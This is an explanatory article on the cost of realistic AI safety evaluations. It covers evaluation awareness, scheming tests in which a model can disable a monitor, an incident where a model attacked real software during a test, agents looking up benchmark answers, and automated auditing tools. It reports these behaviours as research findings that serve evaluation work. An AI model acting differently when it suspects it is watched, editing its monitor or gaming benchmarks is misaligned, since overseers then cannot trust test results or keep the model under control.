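# The cost and scalability of realistic evaluation environments for AI systems

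## Why realistic tests are wanted and what makes up their cost

An evaluation environment is the setting in which developers or outside evaluators observe how an AI model behaves. It includes the instructions the model receives, the files and tools it can access, and the real or simulated people it deals with. An environment can be as simple as one typed question or as complex as a working copy of a company's software, where an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) may spend hours on a job. Evaluators use these environments before and after a model's release to look for harmful behaviour such as sabotaging research, cheating on a task or tampering with oversight. Developers report many of the findings in system cards, the documents that accompany new models.

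Evaluators assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would in real work. That assumption fails if the model can tell that it is being tested and changes its behaviour as a result. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested rather than used for real work. *Verbalized evaluation awareness* is the part that the model states in its output or visible reasoning. The usual remedy is more *realism*, which means making the test harder to tell from real use. Realism costs money that could instead buy *coverage*, meaning a wider range of situations and behaviours, or more samples of each.

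### How awareness distorts a result

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the most capable models. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model can consider that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic's system card, examined in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), gives a stricter figure for the same model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states went through transcripts of automated audits, tests in which one model invents a scenario and plays the users and tools for another. A judge model then assessed whether a sense of being tested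 had shaped some concrete choice, and concluded that it had in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.

The effect on a measured rate is simple arithmetic. If a model recognises a share *a* of its tests, then

measured rate = *a* × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when it does not).

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tasks it believes are real and never in a test it recognises. Evaluators will measure a rate of 1% if it recognises half its tests, and 0.08% if it recognises 96% of them. In real use the rate stays near 2%, because models seldom seem to suspect they are being tested. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) looked for the broader habit of reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario, and confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with the company's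 coding agent.

The most direct evidence that models behave better when they recognise a test comes from experiments that edit a model's reasoning. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn describes work that Apollo Research, an evaluation group, did with OpenAI on the model o3. Covert misbehaviour rose when the researchers deleted test-aware passages from the model's reasoning, and fell when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none. Neither edit accounted for all of the behaviour, and Hobbhahn offers only guesses as to why. Test awareness seems to be a by-product of ordinary training. OpenAI found that it rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests during reinforcement learning (training by reward) that was meant to improve capabilities and included no alignment tests.

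Other results fit less well. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) made audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 much harder to distinguish from real coding sessions and saw no significant change in how often the model cheated on an impossible task. They acknowledge that a model might change its behavior only when it is nearly certain whether it is being audited.

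A model that believes its targets are simulated may also behave worse in a test than in use. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people's software during an AISI cybersecurity test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found in replications that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence anyway. That seems right, though good behaviour in a test the model recognises is much weaker evidence than it appears.

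The error therefore usually, but not always, leads tests to overrate safety, and its size is mostly unknown. cheema criticises the Mythos 5.2 system card on this point, saying that Anthropic measures how common awareness is but gives almost no estimate of how it affects behaviour.

### Tells in the environment and tells in the task

A model can recognise a test because the environment seems artificial, with a suspiciously convenient tool, a file system containing only four files, or a user whose messages don't read like a real user's. It can also recognise a test because the task is implausible, as when an agent a few minutes into a routine job finds an unguarded chance to prevent its own shutdown.

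Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested the realism of the environment separately from that of the task. They built an imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, by inspecting the requests that the real program sends. They then summarised real jobs that AISI staff had given Claude Code and reran them in the imitation. When asked to tell the imitation from the real sessions, most models did worse than chance, and the best reached 62% accuracy. The environment was therefore hard to recognise when the work was ordinary. The team then added opportunities to sabotage safety research to the same imitation, and every model they compared could pick out those transcripts, often citing the high stakes and the sensitive subject.

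Kissane and colleagues met the same limit in a shutdown scenario, where they gave the model running the audit real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. When the scenario was paired with real conversations from a mixed set, it was still judged the more realistic of the two close to 0% of the time. Rewriting the scenario alone to be more detailed and plausible raised that rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials brought it only to 19.3%. In cheating scenarios, where the task was ordinary debugging, the same materials had raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

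Spending more money mostly improves the test environment, through better data and better copies of tools. It does not make an implausible temptation plausible, and many of the risks that worry evaluators arise only in situations that are rare or have not yet occurred.

Some of this recognition may be harmless. Souly and colleagues point out that if the model would be suspicious of the same tasks in real use, the test still represents its behavior. Kissane and colleagues provide some support for this. When they compared real conversations with one another, their judge model, Sonnet 4.5, tended to mistake the harmful ones for tests. But the argument applies only when the test's mix of tasks matches the mix in real use, which is seldom the case for high-stakes tasks.

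### Measuring realism

The percentages in the shutdown example are *realism win rates*. A judge model reads two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and picks the more realistic one. The win rate is the share of pairings in which it picks the test, so 50% means it picks test and real transcripts equally often. Kissane and colleagues compared each test transcript with 25 or 30 real ones.

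Win rates and verbalized awareness err in opposite directions as measures of whether a model knows it is being tested. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) notes that counting what models say gives a lower bound on awareness, because a model can recognise a test without writing so. The win rate records whether a model can tell a test from real use when it is asked to and has a real transcript for comparison. A model in the middle of a job may never consider the question, so the awareness implied by a low win rate is closer to an upper bound. The gap between the two measures can be very wide. In the paper's standard audits of GPT-5.5, the model hardly ever mentioned being tested, but when asked, it picked out the audit in about 99% of pairings.

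A model's silence about being tested is also hard to interpret because training may have taught it not to write its suspicions down. In one of OpenAI's tests, where a model could falsify safety logs, the rate of reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between a late training checkpoint and the released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet say whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only learned to leave its suspicions unwritten. Anthropic reports that, for an update to its auditing tool Petri, it revised scenarios by hand until models voiced less suspicion. It expects unvoiced suspicion to fall as well but has no concrete evidence of how much. Anthropic also concedes in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic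 flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

The win rate also has faults. In *Measuring eval awareness*, Menon swapped the order of the two transcripts and found that judges favoured whichever came second, by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 as judge and by 7 to 9 with Opus 4.5. When the same judges scored transcripts one at a time, they rated every test below every real conversation, which implies a win rate of zero. But when Sonnet 4.5 compared transcripts in pairs, with the order balanced, the tests won 28% to 45% of the time. A win rate can therefore make a test look more realistic than it is, so "upper bound" here describes a tendency, not a guarantee.

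The 50% win rate that would indicate parity also needs checking against real data. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) entered genuine coding sessions in the contest as if they were tests, and these won 43% of the time against other genuine sessions. Audits built from scratch won 29% of the time. Their shortfall should be measured from 43% instead of 50%, which reduces it from 21 points to 14. Win rates from different studies are not directly comparable, since each depends on the study's judge and its stock of real transcripts.

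### The parts of the bill

The cost of a set of tests can be written as

total = build cost + *n* × (running + grading + share reviewed × human review) + supervision and expected cost of accidents,

where *n* is the number of tests. Anthropic, introducing Petri, lists the manual work as constructing environments, running models, reading transcripts and aggregating results, which covers most of the terms.

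Build cost covers writing scenarios, copying tools and inventing data before the first test. It now also includes making the test believable to the model, which older tests did not need. Hobbhahn says that good tests take much longer to build for this reason, and that accuracy does not always help. One of his group's tests concerned a successor to OpenAI's o4-mini. The model mistakenly treated GPT-5 as its only possible successor, so the team had to change the whole setup to match.

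The running cost is mainly computing for the model under test and any models that play its users and tools. An LLM judge, a language model that scores transcripts in place of a human reader, usually does the grading. People then read some of the transcripts, and skipping this step is risky. Anthropic tried its pre-release audit on three models that it knew engaged in sabotage. The automated auditor found one by itself. The other two were found only when a person read a selection of the transcripts that had scored highest for concerning behaviour.

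The last term covers the people and software that watch a test while it runs, plus the chance of harm multiplied by its cost. It is close to zero for a typed question, but for an agent with real tools it depends on the sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent from reaching outside systems. Anthropic traced four incidents to cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the open internet, and its search for further cases included having a model review 9.2 million flagged transcripts. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reported no real-world harm from the Mythos 5 attack, but the institute still had to pay for an investigation and extensive work on sandboxing and monitoring.

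The evaluator pays the build cost once, whatever the value of *n*. The terms inside the brackets make up the marginal cost, the price of one more test. Suppose an environment costs $60,000 to build, each test costs $5 to run and $1 to grade, and a reviewer reads 2% of transcripts at $100 apiece. These prices are made up and leave out supervision and accidents. The marginal cost is $8, so 100 tests cost $608 each on average, and 20,000 tests cost $11 each. If the reviewer had to read every transcript, the marginal cost would be $106 and the 20,000 tests would cost $2.18 million in total, including $2 million for reading.

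Reuse therefore makes an expensive environment affordable, but only until models can recognize it. Descriptions and transcripts of a test can end up in training data, or the test may resemble others that a model has seen. Hobbhahn reports that one OpenAI model often wrote that it remembered seeing tasks before. Some of those memories may be false, as OpenAI notes, but a model that falsely remembers a test still suspects that it is being tested. The build cost is better thought of as the price of a limited number of useful tests than as a one-off payment, and nobody knows that number in advance.

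### What a run without failures proves

Serious misbehaviour is often rare, and evaluators commonly see none at all. The rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate after such a result. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper limit at 95% confidence. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this limit is close to 3/*n* when *p* is small.

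| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Total cost at the prices above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% (about 1 in 33) | $60,800 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% (about 1 in 333) | $68,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% (about 1 in 6,667) | $220,000 |

At these prices the step from 100 tests to 1,000 is a bargain. It would not be if each test needed an expert's afternoon.

Independence is hard to achieve. Running one scenario twenty thousand times teaches us a lot about that scenario but little about others. Lim and Neo's data show how strongly results can cluster, although the data are for realism scores, not failures. They made 90 audits from ten real sessions, and differences between sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in realism. Under the standard correction for clustered samples, those 90 audits provide about as much information about average realism as 11 independent ones.

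The bound also holds only for behaviour under test conditions. The worst case is a model that recognises 96% of its tests and behaves perfectly in all of those. Of 1,000 tests without a failure, only about 40 then show how it acts when it thinks the work is real, so the bound for that behaviour is 3/40, or 7.5%, instead of 0.3%. Getting back to 0.3% just by running more tests would take 25,000 of them. Even that is optimistic, because the tests a model fails to recognise are likely to be those with the least temptation to misbehave.

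## Synthetic prompts and public agent benchmarks

A tight bound on a failure rate takes thousands of tests without a failure, so the price of each test limits how tight a bound an evaluator can afford. The cheapest tests are short exchanges that one language model writes and another answers, and the most expensive are single tasks that take an agent hours. Published prices come mostly from capability benchmarks, but they are a fair guide to the price of testing for misbehaviour, because the price depends on how long a run lasts and hardly at all on what the grader checks for.

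### Synthetic items for a few cents

In *SynAE*, Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026) describe a way to check synthetic tests of tool-using agents against real records of the same work. Their three datasets hold 200 to 260 items each. In one, the agent has to make the right searches for a user who wants sightseeing advice. They estimate that processing a dataset with GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model, would cost under $5, or at most 2.5 cents an item. This covers using a judge model to check the reference answers and having agents attempt the items. It excludes writing the items, but a few more model calls for each should not change the order of magnitude.

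Cheap items can differ greatly from real use. When a model wrote sightseeing conversations from instructions alone, only 4% of the final outputs were close to a real conversation on the researchers' measure. When it first saw five randomly chosen real conversations, 47% were. Swapping keywords to add variety cost even less, but it broke some items, because a user who asked about sport might still get a reply about museums. Real data and a better generator can therefore make even cheap items somewhat more realistic. However, the measures compare wording and tool use, and do not show whether a model would think an item was a test.

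*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost per item of running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 19 ordinary question sets and four agent benchmarks. The cost ranges from $0.004 to $0.12 for the question sets and from $0.38 to $1.89 for the agent benchmarks. The median for the agent benchmarks is about 120 times the median for the question sets.

### What an agent run costs

The fullest public accounts come from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a Princeton-led project that runs many agents through the same software and logs every model call. The team tested nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. One pass of the cheapest benchmark averaged $13, while one pass of Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 web tasks, averaged over $450. The team did not run Claude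 Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from the EvalEval Coalition, a group that studies AI evaluation, reports the costs of running agent benchmarks. The most expensive run of GAIA, which has 165 questions that require web research, cost $2,829, or $17 a question. One evaluation on PaperBench, in which an agent reproduces 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500. About $8,000 of that pays for the agent's model calls, and $1,320 pays for a judge model that grades the work.

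The PaperBench figure is based on o1, an OpenAI model that is now about two years old, and prices have changed since. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) reports 156 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, for about $115 at list prices, or about 74 cents a run. A short agent task therefore still costs far more than a synthetic item.

Model price accounts for much of the spread. In September 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens (word fragments) of input, and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. The number of tokens matters as much, and it grows faster than the length of the task, because an agent's model normally rereads the whole transcript at every step. If each of *s* steps adds *t* tokens, the model reads

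*t* × *s*(*s* + 1)/2

tokens in all. Forty steps of 2,000 tokens come to 1.64 million, which cost $24.60 at the higher price and 16 cents at the lower. Twenty steps cost about a quarter as much. Providers charge less for text they have cached, so real bills grow more slowly than this, but a long task is still disproportionately expensive.

The harness, the software that gives the model its prompt, tools and memory, determines how many steps an agent takes and how much it reads at each step. On Online Mind2Web, one combination of harness and model cost $1,577 and another cost $171, and the cheaper one was two points more accurate. The two combinations used different models, so the difference can't be attributed to the harness alone. The EvalEval article cites a cleaner comparison, a $22,000 sweep by Exgentic, which found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks and traced much of it to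 the harness. A larger token budget does not reliably improve results. Kapoor and colleagues found that setting a model to reason for longer left its accuracy the same or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons.

The leaderboard's $40,000 cost covered only one run of each task per configuration, and agents' results vary between runs. Eight runs of everything would cost about $320,000. The article gives the example of a customer-service benchmark where success fell from 60% on one run to 25% when an agent had to succeed on all eight. If every task had had the same 60% chance of success, only 1.7% (0.6⁸) would have passed all eight runs. So the agents could do some tasks reliably and succeeded at others by luck, and one run isn't enough to distinguish them. One run can also miss misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in 5% of runs of a scenario, eight runs have a 34% chance of showing it, compared with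 5% for one run.

Labour adds to the cost. Setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before the leaderboard's shared software cut it to hours. Faults still get through. The team had already paid for the runs when it found that one harness for the customer-service benchmark had contained examples from the test itself.

This spending does not make a benchmark hard to recognise. Kapoor and colleagues found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task, which is a very clear sign that they recognised it.

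### How far a benchmark can be cut

Evaluators have known for some years how to shrink static question sets. HELM, a large suite from Stanford, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models, and later researchers found that 100 to 200 times less computing gave nearly the same ranking. Another team cut a 14,000-question test to 100 questions with about 2% error. Large cuts work because most questions in a big set don't help rank models. Every model gets the easy ones right and the hardest ones wrong, so models differ only on the small remainder.

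Many of these methods are based on item response theory, which comes from educational testing. If a model passes an item with probability *p*, the information the item gives about the model's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This is greatest at *p* = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) applied the idea to agents by keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had passed. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, a reduction by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3, which the EvalEval article rounds to 2 to 3.5. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.94 with those from the full benchmark. Predictions of the actual scores were much less accurate when the agents or harnesses were new.

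The saving is small partly because agent benchmarks start small. Those in Ndzomga's study had 45 to 307 tasks, so there was less redundancy to remove, and each task that stayed still needed a full run. Harnesses are the other obstacle, since a model may do well in one and badly in another. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, reanalysed the leaderboard's data with a formula that separates these effects. In simplified notation,

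reliability of a ranking = *M* / (*M* + *T*/*n* + *H*/*h* + *E*/(*nh*)),

where *M* is the variance due to lasting differences between models, *T* the variance due to models suiting particular tasks, *H* the variance due to models suiting particular harnesses, and *E* the remaining noise. The evaluator chooses the number of tasks *n* and the number of harnesses *h*. More tasks shrink *T*/*n* and *E*/(*nh*) but leave *H*/*h* untouched. On Online Mind2Web, an infinite supply of similar tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. An evaluator there would do better to buy a second harness, and anyone who tests for misbehaviour in a single harness should worry about the same thing.

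Newer work has exceeded the 2 to 3.5 range. Hardy and colleagues project that about 14 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks would rank models tolerably well for $8,144, instead of more than $47,000 for the full set. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, preserves rankings with 50 of the 295 tasks in one benchmark but needs 52 of 63 in another. *EarlyEval* (2026) keeps all the tasks but stops a run once its outcome looks settled. That would be risky in a test for misbehaviour, where the harmful act may come at the end.

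The largest saving comes from not running agents at all. Song and colleagues selected about 100 cheap questions whose results predict a model's score on an agent benchmark. Across 14 models, the predictions were off by less than 4 points on average and ranked about 85% of model pairs correctly, for under 1% of the cost of running the benchmark. The method works because the questions measure skills that agent tasks also require, such as planning and writing code. Nobody has shown that a model's answers to such questions predict whether it will sabotage a task.

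### Rankings and rare failures

All these methods are designed to preserve a ranking, which is a weaker goal than finding rare failures and in some ways an opposite one. A task that models fail once in a thousand runs carries about 1/250 of the information, measured by *p*(1 − *p*), of one they fail half the time, so a method built for ranking discards it first. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), at least 95% of the tested configurations passed each of 28 tasks, 26 of which concerned resisting unsafe pressure or reporting misconduct. The paper marks them as candidates for replacement, which is sensible for a leaderboard, but a safety evaluator would want to run those 26 tasks many more times. Ndzomga likewise advises against the mid-difficulty filter when the evaluator needs an absolute claim rather than a comparison.

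By the rule of three, a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. At the prices above, these would cost:

| Kind of test | One test | 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic tool-use item (Wang and colleagues) | up to $0.025 | up to $75 |
| Static question (Song and colleagues) | $0.004 to $0.12 | $12 to $360 |
| Average leaderboard run (Kapoor and colleagues) | $1.84 | about $5,500 |
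| GAIA question in the most expensive pass | $17 | about $51,000 |
| PaperBench paper, with grading | $475 | about $1.4 million |

These sums cover one model and exclude the cost of building the tests and having people read the transcripts. A developer could easily afford 3,000 average runs, but many academic groups could not. Hardly anyone would pay for that many runs as long as PaperBench's, so a claim that a model almost never misbehaves on day-long tasks will usually rest on evidence from shorter tasks.

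The EvalEval article proposes another saving, in which evaluators publish full logs in a shared format so that nobody pays for the same runs twice. It argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than every compression method combined. This seems right for capability benchmarks, but publishing transcripts from tests of misbehaviour shortens the tests' useful life.

### Rewriting old scheming tests

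Since synthetic text is cheap, an obvious way to save money is to have a model rewrite an existing test until it looks real. *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* (Ivanov and Kadochnikov, 2025) tried this on Apollo Research's tests for scheming, in which a model pursues its own goal while seeming to comply. In a typical scenario, the model's system prompt gives it one goal, and it then finds a company memo that puts a different goal first. It learns that a monitor will shut it down if it disobeys, and that it can edit the monitor's settings.

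The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as both judge and editor. The judge read a scenario and estimated the probability that it was a test. The editor then used the judge's reasoning to rewrite the scenario, trying to remove the giveaways while keeping the conflict of goals and the monitor, and the judge scored the new version. The original scenarios scored 0.90 to 0.98, while the researchers' own real agent prompts mostly scored 0.10 to 0.35. After three to five rounds of simple rewriting, the scores had not moved, and the scenarios had changed so much that they barely worked as tests.

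They then tried heavier edits. They doubled the length of the prompts twice, to between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens, changed the user's goal a second time midway, softened the dilemma, and added jargon and typing mistakes. With everything combined and two rounds of rewriting, the scores fell to between 0.80 and 0.90.

The judge's stated reasons suggest that surface edits had little effect because they changed the task's surroundings, while the tells were in the task itself. The judge mentioned the contradiction between the system prompt and later instructions in 97% of cases, threats against the AI in 89% and references to monitoring in 83%. These elements make up the test, so removing them would leave nothing to measure. Ivanov noted in the discussion under the post that when the editor was free to drop the conflict, the judge stopped calling the scenario a test.

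The experiment has weaknesses. The same model wrote and judged the text, and asking a model whether something is a test suggests to it that it might be. The scores may also understate progress. A commenter who had built similar tests found that Claude models' estimates tended to stay between 0.7 and 0.9 until an environment was convincing enough, then drop suddenly to between 0.1 and 0.3, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.83 might be real progress. Ivanov has since said that models asked twice why a prompt looks like a test often give quite different reasons, so the feedback that guided the editor may be unreliable. The study measured only suspicion, not whether the rewritten scenarios changed what a model did.

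Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, measured how models' behaviour changed when prompts were made more realistic. They took 371 role-playing prompts, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write seven versions of each, and kept the version that scored as most like real use on a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. The share of prompts that the probe classed as real use rose only from 14.8% to 26.4%. Yet deceptive answers fell by an average of 25 percentage points across six models, whereas the usual worry is that models behave worse when a prompt seems real.

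The rewriting may have changed the task, though. In the paper's example, the original prompt tells the model to play an employee who spreads rumours about a rival, while in the rewritten prompt a user asks for advice on how to spread them. A model can play the employee but refuse to give the advice, even if it does not recognize either prompt as a test. The probe's results are also doubtful, because *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that probes of this kind mostly respond to benchmark-style layout, which the rewriting removed.

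Simple edits have had more encouraging results with newer models, at least in what the models say. The post *scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes scenarios that opened with a memo saying that someone would log and review the model's actions. Models voiced suspicion of a test in 60% to 87% of runs. When a dull pre-launch note replaced the memo, the rate fell to 40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 20% for Gemini Flash and zero for DeepSeek-R1. There were only ten runs per model, and zero in ten is compatible with a true rate of about 26%. Deleting an announcement that a test is under way takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing first, but it did not change how the models acted.

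The same project shows that cheap grading can make the results of an inexpensive test unreliable. In one condition, an automatic scorer that looked for secret sabotage recorded a response from Claude Opus 4.6 in 12% of runs and missed the model's open objections in the other 88%. Another scorer counted an empty starting file as a violation, and 676 of the 712 runs this affected were false alarms.

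Ivanov later moved to a different method, LURE, which Ahlqvist and colleagues describe as adding a test prompt to the end of a real agent's recorded work. He reports that models could not distinguish the resulting tests from production data. He also finds that chat tests are much easier to make realistic than agent tests, and that text-only agent tests are easier than those that use the internet or a computer screen.

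## Spending more compute on simulated scenarios

An evaluator who uses a fixed prompt has one chance to make the scenario look real. In an automated audit, a second model called the auditor makes up the scenario as it goes along, so evaluators can use extra compute to make each step more believable.

### How a Petri audit runs

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for such audits, in October 2025. The company has used it to assess the alignment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic later handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software.

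Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes the steps of an audit. The auditor starts from a seed instruction, a short description of the kind of scenario to create. For one seed, the auditor plays a user near the start of a manic episode to test whether the model will support destructive plans. The auditor writes a system prompt for the model under test, declares any tools the scenario needs and sends an opening message. In this case, the user might ask for help planning a drive to Nevada that night, after emptying a savings account.

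The model replies, and the auditor reads the reply and writes the next user message or tool result. If the model objects to the Nevada plan, the auditor can roll the conversation back and ask about a spontaneous road trip instead. The model keeps no memory of the abandoned branch. When the auditor stops, or after 30 turns by default, a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on dozens of behaviours. It also scores the audit, so evaluators can discard runs where the auditor handled the scenario badly.

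The auditor makes up the result of each tool call, so nobody has to build a software environment. A payroll database or a shutdown script exists only as text in the conversation. Setup takes only as long as writing and testing a seed, and a harmful action can't reach a real system. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an experiment on how far models rely on their written reasoning. The experiment took more than an afternoon to build from scratch and about 15 minutes to recreate in Petri.

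The running cost is also low. Ahlqvist and colleagues paid between $0.83 and $1.53 for an ordinary audit, depending on the model under test and excluding the cost of the judge. At those prices, one pass through the 181 seeds in Petri's second release would cost about $150 to $280. According to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, the auditor usually uses the most tokens because it processes the whole conversation again before every move.

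In this arrangement, the environment can only be as good as the auditor's imitation of it. Anthropic warns that an auditor may struggle to simulate complex software or large calculations. The simulated users also write differently from people in real chats. They used the word "curious" 233 times as often and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. These figures come from 2025 auditors, and newer ones may have different habits.

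Petri's own remedy is a realism filter. A model scores each of the auditor's moves before the model under test sees it, and sends implausible ones back for rewriting. In tests for Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), the filter cut verbalized evaluation awareness on Claude models by a median of 37.2%. Hand-edited seeds cut it by 21.7%, and the two together by 47.3%. However, the hand edits also placed temptations later in the conversation and surrounded them with routine material. Some models then missed the temptation altogether, so their good scores were weak evidence that they would resist it.

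Improving one part of a simulated scenario may not make the whole realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes giving the auditor a separate generator of lifelike user messages. Individual messages became harder to tell from real ones, but whole audits did not. The paper attributes this to the harmful scenarios and the unnatural course of the conversations.

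### Refining every move

Ahlqvist and colleagues developed *critique refinement*, which reworks every move the auditor makes. The auditor first drafts the move, such as a user message or a tool result. A copy of the model under test reads the conversation so far, the draft and the seed, and writes advice on making the draft look more like real use. The auditor then writes a new version, and another copy of the model picks whichever of the two looks more like real use. That version goes into the next round of criticism.

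Several such chains can run in parallel from different first drafts, and their winners then compete in a knockout tournament. Only the overall winner enters the conversation. The auditor's record of the turn omits the critiques and losing drafts, which would otherwise accumulate in its context.

With *N* parallel chains and *I* refinements in each, one turn takes

- *N*(1 + *I*) auditor calls, one for each draft or revision
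- *NI* critiques
- *N*(1 + *I*) − 1 comparisons, since every candidate but the winner loses exactly once
- one reply from the model under test.

Each turn takes *N*(2 + 3*I*) calls, where *N* is the number of chains and *I* is the number of refinements per chain. An ordinary audit has one chain and no refinements, so it needs two calls a turn. The paper's main setting has four chains with two refinements each, so it needs 32 calls a turn: 12 auditor calls, 8 critiques, 11 comparisons and one reply. Over 30 turns, that makes 960 calls instead of 60.

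The team ran 149 seeds on four models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor throughout. The costs below are averages over 50 of those seeds, and the win rates cover all 149.

| Model under test | Ordinary audit | Refined audit, corrected cost | Refined audit, measured cost | Realism win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.93 | $19.2 | $38.1 | 10% → 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1.44 | $33.8 | $79.3 | 2% → 7% |
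| GPT-5.5 | $1.53 | $28.0 | $37.7 | 1% → 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.83 | $23.9 | $29.6 | 14% → 23% |

The corrected costs account for a caching fault in the team's software. Providers charge about a tenth of the usual price to reread stored text, but Anthropic charges a quarter more than the usual price to store it. The software stored the shared conversation together with the candidate text, which differed from call to call. As a result, the critique and comparison calls repeatedly stored the conversation at the higher price and almost never reread it at the lower one. For Sonnet 4.6, storage made up 73% of the measured cost.

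The corrected figures assume that the software stores the conversation once a turn and then rereads it. They were recalculated from the logs and, according to the paper, are accurate to within about 25%. The measured figures for GPT-5.5 and Gemini are upper limits, because their logs did not record caching.

Even at the corrected prices, a refined audit costs 18 to 29 times as much as an ordinary one, although it makes only 16 times as many calls per turn. Longer audits probably explain part of the gap. The share of audits that reached the 30-turn limit rose from 9% to 38% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 18% to 72% for GPT-5.5.

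The extra cost works out to roughly $1.10 per percentage point gained in win rate for Sonnet 4.6, $2.60 for Gemini, $5.30 for GPT-5.5 and $6.50 for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 still picked out the refined audit in 93% of pairings.

An earlier version of the method used 11 refinements and a stronger auditor, Opus 4.7, and its results depended heavily on which model judged the audits. With Haiku 4.5, a small model that mistook most of the audits for real use even before refinement, the win rate rose from 66% to 83%. It rose from 12% to 35% with Sonnet 4.6 and from 3% to 11% with Opus 4.7. An evaluator who refines audits until they convince one model should expect to spend more compute when a new model is better at recognizing them.

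Adding refinements helps much more than adding chains. On Sonnet 4.6, a single chain with 16 refinements raised the win rate from 9% to 34%, while drafting up to eight candidates without criticism barely changed it. This is probably because a critique identifies a particular giveaway that the next draft can remove, whereas fresh drafts repeat the auditor's usual habits. The team still chose a mixture of the two approaches for its main runs, because long chains moved the audits further from their seeds.

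Voiced suspicion fell further than the win rates would suggest, so an evaluator who tracked only voiced suspicion would overrate the improvement. To check the judge models, one researcher rated 65 transcripts that at least one judge had flagged for awareness, mostly without knowing which method had produced them. Of 52 pairs of ordinary and refined audits, the refined audit showed less awareness in 31, more in 4 and the same amount in 17. These counts assume that transcripts no judge flagged showed no awareness.

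### Longer audits for similar money

Evaluators could instead use the same compute to make more attempts at drawing out bad behaviour. To test this, Ahlqvist and colleagues re-enabled rollbacks, which they had disabled in the other runs, raised the limit from 30 turns to 235, and stopped the auditor from finishing early. The median audit then contained eight branches for Sonnet 4.6, nine for Opus 4.8 and five for GPT-5.5.

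The team scored every branch and looked at the most concerning and the most realistic one from each audit. The top scorer among several branches wins partly by luck, so they chose the most realistic branch using half of the comparisons with real transcripts and measured its win rate on the other half. Without this split, Sonnet 4.6's win rate would have been 26% instead of 18%.

| Model under test | Ordinary audit | Most realistic branch | Critique refinement |
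|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 18% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 5.5% |

These win rates differ slightly from the earlier ones because they come from 50 seeds and half as many real transcripts. Searching through the branches essentially did not improve realism for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

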